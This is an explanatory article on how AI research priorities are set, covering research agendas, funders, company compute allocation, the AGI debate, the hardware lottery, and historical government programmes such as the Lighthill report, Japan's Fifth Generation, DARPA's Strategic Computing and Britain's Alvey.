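# Coordinated research agendas and ad hoc work in AI research

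## What is a research agenda, and what does it mean for research to be coordinated?

A research agenda is a written statement of which problems or questions researchers should work on, and why. Governments, companies, scientific societies, charities and sometimes individuals write them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a research field since the 1950s, but for most of that time the field has had no shared agenda. Researchers picked problems that interested them, that someone would fund, or that the computers of the day could handle. Research is ad hoc when each group picks its problems case by case, with no priorities shared across groups. The term is not a criticism, since plenty of good science is ad hoc.

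Many recent agendas come from AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. The field includes alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

Anyone who writes a research agenda hopes to change problem choice, which is a researcher's or team's decision about what to work on. The sociologist Uwe Schimank (2025), in *Who Decides a Scientist's Research Agenda?*, counts theories and methods as part of that decision, along with the topic. By that standard, a professor who may study any question but can't get the laboratory she needs for her method has lost some of her freedom to choose.

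Choosing a research problem also involves risk. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied this choice in biomedical chemistry, where scientists can further study known chemicals and the known links between them, or look for new chemicals and links. Fewer scientists looked for new ones, and those who did ran a higher risk of being ignored by colleagues but had a better chance of a big success. Scientists' own explanations of their choices are of limited use, because their stated motives don't always match their observed behaviour. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Research topic choice*, a review of studies from several disciplines, list this mismatch among the questions that remain unexplained.

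Malone and Crowston, in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, describe coordination as managing dependencies among activities. Research has many such dependencies. If two teams solve the same problem in the same year, one of them may have wasted the year. If a team builds a measuring tool, the tool is of little use unless other teams need the measurement. When groups choose research problems, coordination is any arrangement that makes one group's choice depend on what other groups do or on what the field needs. It doesn't require anyone to be in charge, and it doesn't guarantee a good choice, since a whole field can coordinate on a poor problem.

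### Agendas, roadmaps, rankings and calls for proposals

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023, has published a fairly typical agenda, *Our Research Agenda*, which it calls a snapshot of its current priorities. The agenda names six areas of risk, including the use of AI in cyberattacks, crime committed with AI's help, and AI systems that manipulate people. The institute says it chose these areas because the harm could be severe and widespread or threaten national security, the most advanced AI makes it worse, and a government-backed organisation is well placed to work on it. In one of the cyberattack studies it would like to do next, people with little skill would attempt cyber tasks with help from an AI model, and others would attempt the same tasks with only the internet.

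Those planned studies have no deadlines, whereas a roadmap is a series of steps with dates. The Computing Research Association (CRA), an American body, helped to organise one for AI in 2018 and 2019. For CRA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, 91 researchers from universities and companies took part in three workshops, where they wrote milestones for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead on the way to 20-year goals. Because the milestones had dates, a reader in 2024 could check whether the field had reached the five-year ones, which would not be possible with a list of interesting questions. The terms overlap in practice, and the *Roadmap* also calls itself a research agenda.

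*Deliberative Priority Setting*, a guide from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, defines priority setting for research as determining, weighting and ranking specific topics or questions. Many agendas do not rank their topics. It is much easier to agree that six risks all deserve work than to agree which one should go unfunded.

Finally, in a call for proposals, a funder names a topic, sets money aside for it and invites researchers to apply. The economist Kyle Myers studied such calls at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*, he found that scientists responded much more readily when the topic was close to their existing work, and that it costs a lot to get them to change direction. This evidence comes from medicine, and AI researchers may find it easier or harder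 to change direction.

### Five ways to coordinate research

The most direct way to coordinate research is for a manager to decide what an organisation's staff work on. Google moved in this direction in 2026. Love, Ghaffary and colleagues report in *Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* that the company put its AI research and operations under one executive, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and gathered many of the leaders working on Gemini, its main AI model, at its Californian headquarters. Google had merged two laboratories in 2023, but their researchers had kept working on different continents, which complicated decisions. Its rival OpenAI has a company-wide target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Managers' control is limited because people can quit. David Silver, a well-known researcher at Google's London laboratory, left in 2026 and started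 a company with $1.1 billion from investors.

Researchers are formally free not to apply for funding that comes with conditions, but those who don't apply may not be able to work. In AI, the resource they need is often computing time. Researchers at OpenAI have to ask top executives for computing credits before a project can start, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said that executives often refused requests from researchers outside large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), or granted too little to test an idea. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's computing power and included hundreds of projects initiated by staff. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a project initiated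 by staff can still need an executive's approval.

In universities, the conditions come with grants. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, call funding the major channel for exercising authority over the content of research. They also describe how researchers get around it. Some make a project appear to fit the funder's priorities better than it does, and some quietly start new work with money from an old grant. They argue that researchers still drift towards applied, mainstream and low-risk topics in response to funders' priorities. But few studies have looked for changes of topic, and those rely mostly on researchers' own accounts in interviews.

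A shared list of problems coordinates research even more loosely. The AI Security Institute, for example, says it wants its agenda to galvanise other research bodies and encourage funding for the field. The agenda binds nobody outside the Institute, so any coordination depends on researchers reading it, agreeing with it, and choosing to work on something from it. The items on such a list may be questions that follow from a stated goal, or practical problems that people can work on with current systems.

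A benchmark, a fixed task and score on which researchers compare methods, reduces the agenda to a single item. The best-known case in AI is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed each year to write programs that recognised what was in the pictures, though no one had assigned them the problem. Everyone could see from the error rates who was ahead. Government funders have also used benchmarks deliberately.

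The problem with benchmarks is that people work on what they can score. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper about AI in the other sciences, gives an example from battery research. An AI system can search for materials that conduct ions well because conductivity is a number. Whether a factory could make the material, or anyone could recycle it, matters just as much for a usable battery but is harder to score. The system optimises conductivity because a person chose that goal.

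Small groups can also coordinate through informal contact, because their members know what the others are doing. From 2004, Geoffrey Hinton led a small programme, funded by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, that brought together Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others who still believed in neural networks (programs that learn through many simple connected units) when much of the field preferred other methods. They met, argued and read each other's drafts. Informal contact can't coordinate ten thousand people, which is one reason large fields turn to money, lists and benchmarks.

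### Who can set priorities in AI

Schimank points out that nobody in Germany can order a professor to research a particular topic, but ministries, funders, publishers and university managers all influence what professors research because they control things professors need. He identifies seven means of influence: regulation, moral pressure on what people may say, time, money, publication, careers and reputation. In his judgement, money, careers and reputation currently narrow a professor's choice the most. His framework covers only professors in Germany, and the ranking is an informed assessment that isn't based on measurements. The framework applies reasonably well to AI research if computing power is added to the list.

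Individual researchers control their own time and skill. A few are in such demand that they can influence an employer by threatening to leave, though this doesn't always work. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knew. People close to him told reporters that the company's leadership turned down his requests for staff and computing power, and that its chief scientist thought the existing approach was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026. Researchers also have some collective control over publication, because they review each other's papers.

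Companies control far more people and computing power than anyone else in the field. Love and colleagues report that Google alone has pledged to spend up to $205 billion on capital investment in 2026 to support its AI plans. Companies can also decide what their employees publish, and they have an interest in what gets published. The Irish Times reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI after suggesting that it was straying from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

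Universities decide whom to hire and promote, how many hours researchers teach, and whether to allow a laboratory. They mostly lack computing power on the scale of the leading companies, so an academic who wants to study the largest models usually needs a company's cooperation or a grant. Philanthropic funders influence research mainly through money, and in a small field even a small amount can have a large effect. Coefficient Giving, an American funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has been among the largest backers of AI safety research.

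Governments also have money, and they can forbid things by law and hire researchers directly. The AI Security Institute, which describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security, has recruited experts from companies and universities. Governments can also restrict publication through secrecy. The Institute's staff say they can't publish all of their methods and objectives because the work is sensitive.

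The physicist John Ziman thought that, across science, control over which problems to study was shifting from individual scientists to funders. "All policy talk about foresight, priorities, accountability etcetera is really focused on 'problem choice'," he told an audience, according to Times Higher Education. He allowed that funders might choose more relevant problems than scientists would by themselves, but worried that a few wild conjectures would never be pursued. In AI today, companies' computing budgets probably affect problem choice more than the public funders he had in mind.

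When so many parties influence a researcher's work, they may produce an outcome that none of them wanted. Schimank compares this to Bob Dylan's song about the death of the boxer Davey Moore, in which the referee, the manager and the crowd each deny that they were at fault. For example, if a ministry raises student numbers, a funder shortens its grants and a university rewards frequent papers, slow projects can disappear even though nobody decided against them.

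### Degrees of coordination

The difference between coordinated and ad hoc research is one of degree, because even a field with no plan and no leader has some coordination. Polanyi (1967) explained why with a thought experiment. If every scientist worked in complete isolation, each would carry on for a while with problems that arose from what everybody knew at the start, but then the good problems would run out and science would stop. Real scientists keep finding good problems because they adjust to one another's results, which Polanyi called coordination by mutual adjustment. Such a field is still less coordinated than it could be, because results come out after the work is done. A team that reads every new paper can still be unaware that four other teams started on its problem last month.

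Fields also have unwritten agendas. As Schimank describes, specialists tend to share a sense of what the next important steps are and how hard each would be. They earn more reputation for the important ones. This is more coordination than Polanyi's minimum but much less than in a laboratory with one leader and one target, and most AI research falls somewhere between those two.

How coordinated research is depends on the scale at which one looks. Managers may coordinate the work closely inside each company while the companies have no common plan. Rivalry can still make one company's choices depend on another's. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google had released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent benchmarks. OpenAI's priorities depended on what Google had done, though nobody had set up the rivalry to coordinate their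 research.

A field can also coordinate closely on methods without its members agreeing on a goal. Teams in the ImageNet contest used the same data and scoring, and after a neural network won by a wide margin in 2012, most of them soon adopted neural networks too. The contest didn't require them to agree on what the research was for. One team might have wanted better photo search, another a car that could detect pedestrians, and a third an explanation of how vision works.

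## Why has AI research so often lacked shared priorities?

AI researchers have worked side by side without a common goal since the field began. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to hold a workshop at Dartmouth College. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, they planned for ten men to spend two months of 1956 finding out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. The proposal also contains a separate research plan from each of the four.

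According to Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, participants in the Dartmouth workshop came at various times and worked on their own projects. They shared a belief that computers could perform intelligent tasks, but they didn't agree on a theory, a method or a choice of problems. That belief was enough to start a field, but it was too broad to help researchers choose between problems, because a chess program, a translation program and a robot arm all count as progress.

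Working without shared priorities was probably sensible in 1956, since nobody knew which problems would turn out to be easy. Researchers still disagree about the field's purpose seventy years later.

### The dispute over AGI

Many researchers and companies now describe the founders' ambition as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI is a bad goal for the field, partly because of an "illusion of consensus" in which people who use the term only seem to agree on what it means. OpenAI, for example, publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a different test,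 based on whether OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could pass either test and fail the other. With definitions this different, two laboratories could both say they were working towards AGI without having any research problem in common.

A large survey gives this argument some support. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed about 99,500 people who had written AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Of the researchers who answered, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest did neither. The survey didn't define AGI, and O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues warn that the answers depend on what each person took the term to mean. The researchers who agreed may therefore have understood the statement in quite different ways.

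Another survey, conducted by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) for a report on the future of AI research, raises a problem for the paper. Of the 475 respondents, 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, a result that O'Donovan and colleagues quote. If most researchers don't put AGI first, it can hardly be the north star of the whole field. It may be the north star of a few very large companies, which is a narrower but still important claim. Only 19% of respondents worked mainly in corporate research, so their answers don't settle what company researchers want.

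Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe a "goal lottery", in which a field adopts a goal because of incentives, circumstances or luck, without good scientific, engineering or social reasons for it. One of their examples is the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which bring researchers reputation and money even when the scores are a poor guide to how well a system works in use. A score can mislead because test questions have leaked into the training data, or because the real task varies more than the test. Another of their examples is deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Much of the field ignored it for decades, while industry invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

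Calling something a goal lottery requires a way to judge a goal's merit apart from whether it won. Researchers can do this for benchmarks by comparing scores with performance in real use. It is harder for deep learning, where critics of the old consensus have the benefit of hindsight. A sceptic in 1985 could correctly point out that neural networks were small, slow to train and couldn't do very much. The charge is also harder to make against AGI than when the paper came out, because general-purpose models have since become much more capable, which gives people better reasons to pursue generality than incentives or luck.

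The paper recommends that the field pursue many specific, clearly stated goals. It considers the reply that a better definition of AGI would be enough, and concedes that some attempts look promising, such as a proposal to define levels of AGI much as engineers define levels of automation for cars. It still rejects AGI as a goal because people usually adopt it to have one unifying vision, and it argues that a field this broad is better off without one. If the field must have an overall goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. But that goal is at least as vague as AGI, and people could just as easily agree to it while meaning different things.

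### Funders backed people and laboratories

A funder can set priorities when researchers have none. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Department of Defense, was the most important funder of American AI research in the 1960s, but it mostly chose not to set them. Its computing office, which J. C. R. Licklider first led in 1962, made large grants to a few laboratories, including those at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie. It picked people it trusted and gave them a lot of freedom over what to study.

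MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* gives an idea of what such a laboratory offered in return for funding. It describes a project with "a variety of goals", united by the search for principles of intelligent behaviour. The work included machines that could handle objects by sight, programs that could understand ordinary language, a new programming language called PLANNER, and some theory. One chapter explains why the laboratory was studying knowledge and learning "rather than, say, theorem-proving or tree-searching", which were popular topics elsewhere. This suggests the laboratory had made the choice itself and was defending it to ARPA.

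A single proposal can't show how ARPA made its decisions, and any laboratory would present its plans as its own idea. The MIT researchers also promised practical applications among their immediate goals, so they must have had some sense of what a military funder wanted. Still, although a laboratory's leaders could give it a strong direction, and some did, nothing in the grants required MIT's direction to fit with Stanford's. From the 1970s onwards, governments tried to steer AI much more closely, sometimes through large national programmes and sometimes by cutting funds.

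### Researchers split over methods

With each laboratory going its own way, it became hard to tell which problems anyone had solved. The American AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about this in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers, he wrote, would give part of a program a name like UNDERSTAND and then half-believe that it understood something. He suggested giving such parts meaningless names to see whether anyone was still impressed. He also complained that researchers described programs they had only partly written, and he asked for more careful reports of failures. The essay was a polemic, and he didn't measure how common these habits were. But if he was right about them, even researchers who wanted to set priorities would have found it difficult, because they couldn't reliably learn from the literature which problems were still open.

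Fifteen years later, Cohen (1991) did the count in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, using the papers from the main American AI conference of 1990. One person read all 160 papers and left out ten that he didn't understand or couldn't classify. For each of the other 150, he recorded what the researchers were trying to do (define a model, present an algorithm or build a system, for example) and how they tried to convince readers that they had done it.

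Most of the papers fell into one of two groups. In 104 model-centred papers, researchers defined formal models or algorithms and usually tried them on simplified puzzles, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. In 37 system-centred papers, researchers built larger programs for more realistic tasks. Only eight papers combined the two approaches, and one fitted neither. AI researchers already called the two styles "neat" and "scruffy".

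| | Model-centred papers | System-centred papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 104 | 37 |
| Described repeated trials on a task, beyond a single example | 33% | 59% |
| Demonstrated performance, among papers with such trials | 91% | 36% |
| Gave hypotheses, predictions or other signs of expecting a particular result | 22% | 11% |

Cohen concluded that the field was dividing more over methods than over subjects. One researcher normally studies vision while another studies planning, and someone can in principle combine their results later. But the model-centred researchers rarely tested their algorithms inside a larger system, and the system-centred researchers rarely analysed what they had built, so neither group produced much that the other could use.

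The counts depend on one reader's judgement, and Cohen says that nobody checked whether a second reader would have classified the papers the same way. Some of the contrast follows from the definitions, since a paper about a system will describe techniques that work as part of a system. But the definitions don't explain why only 25 of the 150 papers stated a hypothesis. Just four reported a negative result. When researchers don't say in advance what they expect, others can't easily learn from the outcome which problem to try next.

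### Hardware and software favoured some ideas

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* said that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of them. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the available machines have mattered much more than the proposal suggested. In her account, a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even when other ideas are just as good.

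Deep learning is her main example. Researchers knew the basic training method by the 1980s, but it took too long to train a network large enough to be useful. Graphics processors, which companies had developed for video games, changed this. They do many simple calculations at once, which happens to be what a neural network needs. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats, among other things, in images from YouTube. A year later, researchers from Stanford and the chip company Nvidia trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics processors. Video game players had paid for much of the chips' development, so nobody had to fund the hardware in the hope that neural networks would work.

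The available software also affects what researchers work on. In the 1980s many AI researchers used Lisp and Prolog, programming languages that make it easy to write programs that manipulate symbols and rules. This made it quicker to try out an idea about logic than a neural network, which required building more of the tools first. Over many small projects, such differences can decide which ideas a field explores, without anybody comparing the ideas themselves.

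It's difficult to test how much hardware mattered, because no one can rerun the 1990s with different chips. "Lottery" also describes the past better than the present. Companies now design chips specifically for neural networks because neural networks work, which makes it more expensive to try anything that needs a different kind of machine. The AAAI report describes AI research as increasingly dependent on large amounts of dedicated hardware. When everyone has the same kind of chip, they tend to try the ideas that run well on it, and the field can look from outside as if it had agreed on a direction.

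### Companies keep their plans private

The need for expensive hardware has also moved research into companies, which can afford it. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, access to computing power gives company researchers an advantage over academics in setting the field's goals. Most researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the result mostly reflects opinion outside the companies. Industry's role also doesn't seem to be their main worry, since fewer than 1% named the norms or direction of AI research when asked for the one thing that worried them most about AI.

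A company's priorities, however clear, don't help to coordinate the field if nobody outside knows what they are, because the mutual adjustment Polanyi described depends on scientists knowing about one another's work. In a panel discussion summarized on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, an American computing research body, one speaker pointed out that published papers understate the dominance of neural networks, because a lot of company research is never published. Plans can be even harder to see than results. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety work listed numerous safety teams at OpenAI but gave its "public alignment agenda" as "None", adding that one researcher there, Boaz Barak, had offered his personal views.

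It is less clear how far the companies control their own researchers. Arb Research argues that it is difficult to treat OpenAI as a single agent, and quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, from the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). The host, Tyler Cowen, had asked how the talents of an employee known online as roon affected what Altman had him work on. "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything," Altman answered, and added that researchers will work on what they want to work on.

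This was a quick answer to a question about one employee, and a chief executive who wants to hire researchers has good reason to tell them they will be free. Earlier in the same interview, Altman said that OpenAI's core task had become simpler and that it was very clear what the company needed to do, including building a lot of infrastructure. He also said that he manages people by finding good ones, getting clear on the goal and then letting them pursue it. Researchers managed this way have a good deal of freedom, but only within a goal that someone else has set.

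OpenAI seems to have had more room for undirected research when it was small. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman recalls that the research laboratory had strong conviction but "no real kind of like action plan", and that its staff were trying to get AI to play video games. By 2026, a project there needed computing credits from top executives, who by some accounts favoured large language models.

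These pieces of evidence are compatible if one separates having an idea from testing it at full scale. Altman may well never tell a researcher what to think about, but computing power is limited, so somebody has to choose which projects get enough for a very large training run. Outsiders can't tell from spending on data centres how concentrated the companies' research is; they would need a breakdown of computing power by project. The safest conclusion is that researchers have much more control over small experiments than over large ones. In AI, large experiments often determine which ideas the rest of the field takes up.

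### How researchers see the range of approaches

Many researchers think the field needs a wider range of methods than the most popular ones. For its 2025 report, AAAI brought together 24 experienced researchers to cover 17 topics and surveyed its wider community. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were mainly in academia, and a fifth were students. In the part of the survey on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and symbols. The report describes formal reasoning as "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI. Of those who answered questions about embodied AI, in which a system learns by acting in a physical or simulated world, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research.

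Survey respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and they tended to choose their own. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, and about three-quarters of those said the topic was relevant to their research. Unsurprisingly, then, the result shows that researchers in less fashionable areas still believe in them. The survey also dates from before March 2025. In it, 76% thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI, and some may have changed their minds as the models have improved.

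The AAAI report also describes a division among people who worry about the harm AI might do. They have mostly formed two communities, one concerned with present harms such as discrimination and the other with what much more capable systems might do in future. The report traces part of this division to the AI winters, periods of disappointment when researchers had promised too much and learned to avoid speculating about the future. It describes the division as artificial, and 56% of respondents to that part of the survey wanted the two communities to coordinate more. One respondent complained that their students graduate and "do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now".

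Researchers who want more coordination may still disagree about what should come first. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their single greatest worry about AI, the most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Misuse, misinformation and lost jobs came next, and 3% named existential risk. People may worry about problems that research can't fix, so their worries aren't necessarily their research priorities. But these answers suggest that a vote on priorities among AI researchers wouldn't produce an obvious winner.

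### Neural networks and the case against a plan

Neural networks are a good example for people who distrust research plans. If a committee had set priorities for all of AI in 1975, it would probably have chosen symbolic methods, which most leading researchers preferred, and it might have ended work on neural networks altogether. No such committee existed, so a minority could keep working on them. Their ideas are now the basis of almost every leading AI system.

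Neural networks had a revival in the second half of the 1980s, so they weren't unpopular for the whole period. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly blame their unpopularity at other times on gatekeeping, in which influential people in a field hold back research agendas that are out of favour. Reviewers and funders can do this one decision at a time, without a shared written plan. The minority working on neural networks also had institutional support, since a Canadian funder chose to pay for Hinton's programme.

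Neural networks are also an unrepresentative example, because people remember them for succeeding. Other neglected ideas may have been just as good but lost all their researchers, and some have survived for decades without leading to anything. Nobody has a list of either kind, so it is impossible to tell from this one case how often a field without a plan rescues a good idea, or how much it spends on bad ones.

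AAAI (2025) drew a more modest lesson from the same history in a submission to the US government. It argued that public funders should support many different approaches, including unpopular ones, because once-neglected work on neural networks later proved so important. Supporting many approaches is itself a priority that someone has to set, and defend whenever money is short. The neural network case is a strong argument against putting everything into one method, but a much weaker one against a plan that keeps, say, a fifth of its budget for methods that most experts expect to fail.

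## What happened when governments planned AI research?

Since the 1970s several governments have tried to set priorities for AI research in their own countries, though no committee has ever set them for the whole field. Britain cut back its AI research after a hostile report and then, ten years later, paid for a national programme. Japan and the United States also began large programmes in the early 1980s. All three programmes fell short of what their founders had promised. A programme can disappoint because its planners chose the wrong technology, because parts that work separately don't work together, or because politicians stop supporting it. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the disappointments don't prove that research can't be planned.

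### The Lighthill report

In the 1960s the University of Edinburgh became a centre of British AI research under Donald Michie, with a large grant from the Science Research Council, which funded university science. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) reports that by the early 1970s the Council was worried that AI wasn't delivering the promised results. Meanwhile, Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres, wanted money for expensive American computers. The Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. He took two months. He charged £491.40 for 39 days' work, according to *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020).

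Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the field into three parts. The first was advanced automation, which had practical uses such as reading printed characters. The second was computer modelling of the brain and nervous system for scientific purposes. The third, which he called "building robots", covered machines or programs that imitate a human ability, such as playing chess or stacking toy blocks, without doing a useful job. Researchers defended this third part as a bridge that would supply ideas to the other two. Lighthill thought the bridge had failed, and that without it there was little reason to treat AI as one field.

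Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities as a problem gets bigger. If a chess player has 30 possible moves at each turn, there are 810,000 ways to play the next four turns and more than 650 billion ways to play the next eight. Programs worked only when people built in a lot of knowledge about one subject. The best chess programs played like good club amateurs, and Lighthill gave most of the credit to the people who had written their rules for judging a position. He wrote that a general-purpose problem solver seemed "as remote as ever". He expected AI to break up over the next 25 years, as its successful parts joined engineering or biology.

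This was a pretty good forecast for the period it covered. In 1997, the last of those 25 years, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching very fast and judging positions with a method that people had tuned for chess. General-purpose systems came after 2000, the point beyond which Lighthill had refused to speculate. They were built from neural networks, which he had mentioned with approval, but only as models of the brain.

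Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly as a result of the report. How much of this Lighthill caused is unclear. He made no costed recommendations and left the decisions to the Council's own boards. Agar found that the Council had steered him at the start, so the report may partly have repeated what the Council already believed. Edinburgh's department was also divided. Its members competed for computer time, and one of its best-known researchers, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, publicly sided with Lighthill. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill, who was not a neutral judge, maintained that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by prompting a reorganisation.

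Lighthill wanted research priorities to come out of open argument. He wrote that where the military pays for AI, scientists tend to avoid disagreeing in public, in the hope of more money for everyone. He thought a poorer country like Britain couldn't afford to spend money that way.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's trade and industry ministry started a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers, which would reason with stored knowledge and handle human language. Within two years the United States and Britain had started their own programmes, partly in response.

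| | Fifth Generation (Japan) | Strategic Computing (US) | Alvey (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Computers that reason with knowledge | Machine intelligence, demonstrated in three military systems | Information technology that British companies could sell |
| Main period | 1982–1992 | 1983–1993 | Five years from 1983, later extended |
| How the parts would fit together | One style of programming, and machines designed to run it | Layers of technology with linked schedules | Joint projects between companies, universities and government laboratories |
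| How it ended | Completed its planned term | Money moved to high-performance computing | Newer programmes took over |

The Japanese engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They built machines with many processors to run such programs. The machines worked, but few companies wanted them, because ordinary computers were improving quickly and most customers had no programs written in that style. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) credit the project with strengthening Japanese computing but conclude that the American lead in AI and software grew during those years.

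Of the three programmes, this is the clearest example of choosing the wrong technical approach. The parts fitted together reasonably well and the government funded the work for the planned ten years, but hardly anybody needed the design as a whole.

Other governments reacted to the project without knowing much about it. In Britain, a member of the House of Lords asked how much Japan was spending. The minister was sure the amount was "fairly substantial", but he had no reliable figures beyond those in an earlier report, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament.

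### Strategic Computing

DARPA, a military agency formerly called ARPA, ran the American programme. It had previously given a few laboratories large grants and let them choose their problems, but this time it wrote a plan. The plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), arranges the technologies in layers. Networks and chip-making services are at the bottom, followed by microelectronics, computers with many processors, and then abilities such as vision, speech and expert reasoning. At the top are three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help commanders of an aircraft carrier group manage a battle.

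Each layer depended on the ones below. The vehicle needed a vision program to detect the road, the program needed a faster computer, and the computer needed better chips. DARPA therefore linked the schedules, so the date of a vehicle demonstration set the deadline for the vision program, which in turn set the deadline for the computer.

The plan combined the ideas of two men who disagreed. Robert Kahn, who first proposed the programme, wanted to develop the underlying technology and see what it made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to tell Congress and the armed forces what they would get for their money, so he insisted on applications with target dates. The applications helped win support for the programme, but DARPA's early budgets favoured Kahn's approach. Of the $295 million planned for the first three years, 54% was for the technology base and 16% for military applications,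 with most of the rest for infrastructure. DARPA expected the applications to take a larger share later.

Kahn and Cooper left within months of each other in 1985, as did Lynn Conway, whose job was to turn their ideas into a working plan. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme. Ronald Ohlander, who managed its AI research, wanted to make a single contractor responsible for assembling the pieces from different laboratories, but he left before fully working out the scheme. Jack Schwartz, who took charge of the computing office in 1987, didn't believe that anyone could coordinate something so complex. He funded whatever was advancing and cut funding for what wasn't, including expert systems. That approach is sensible for a collection of separate projects, but when an application needs every layer, the one that lags behind needs the most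 help.

In 1986 and 1987 a law to reduce the federal deficit forced spending cuts. President Reagan protected his missile defence programme from them, so they fell more heavily on programmes like Strategic Computing.

The programme had technical problems as well as financial and managerial ones. Nobody could build a general expert system that would work on any subject once given the right knowledge. Vision researchers had no reliable method for turning millions of points of light into a picture of a road. DARPA cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though the assistant had produced some useful components. When the programme ended in June 1993, Roland and Shiman write, "only the accountants noticed". It had cost just over $1 billion.

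Some parts of the programme did very well. Speech recognition met or exceeded its 1983 goals, and the navy used two expert systems from the battle management work. DART, a later application for planning military transport, helped move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART alone justified everything DARPA had spent on AI during the programme, though they don't vouch for it. They judge that the programme spent its money at least as effectively as most government research.

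DARPA commissioned this history but later withdrew its funding, and the historians never got full access to the agency's records. But their main conclusion doesn't depend on the records they couldn't see. They compare the programme with the Apollo spacecraft, whose components already existed or were within reach, so planners could work out how to connect them. Strategic Computing needed components that nobody had invented, and Roland and Shiman find it hard to see how any plan could have connected those in advance. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of their book, similarly suggests that many of the goals were premature. DARPA's self-driving vehicle was possible, since driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but it was about thirty years too early.

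### The Alvey programme

Britain's Alvey programme was named after John Alvey, who had chaired the committee that proposed it. The committee estimated that the research would cost £350 million over five years, with £50 million of the work done in universities and £300 million in companies. The government agreed to pay all of the universities' costs and half of the companies', about £200 million in total. The money covered chips, software engineering, the ways people interact with computers, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name for AI of the kind used in expert systems. The government was therefore paying for AI again ten years after the Lighthill report.

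The programme coordinated companies by attaching conditions to its funding. A company had to work with partners, share its results with them and license those results to others on reasonable terms. The committee had wanted the state to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects. Ministers refused because they thought that a company risking only a tenth of the money might do research for its own sake. Opposition speakers in the House of Lords replied that paying only 50% might discourage companies that had to share their results, especially small ones. A company's willingness to pay is some evidence that the research is useful, but companies are less willing to pay for results that their competitors will also get.

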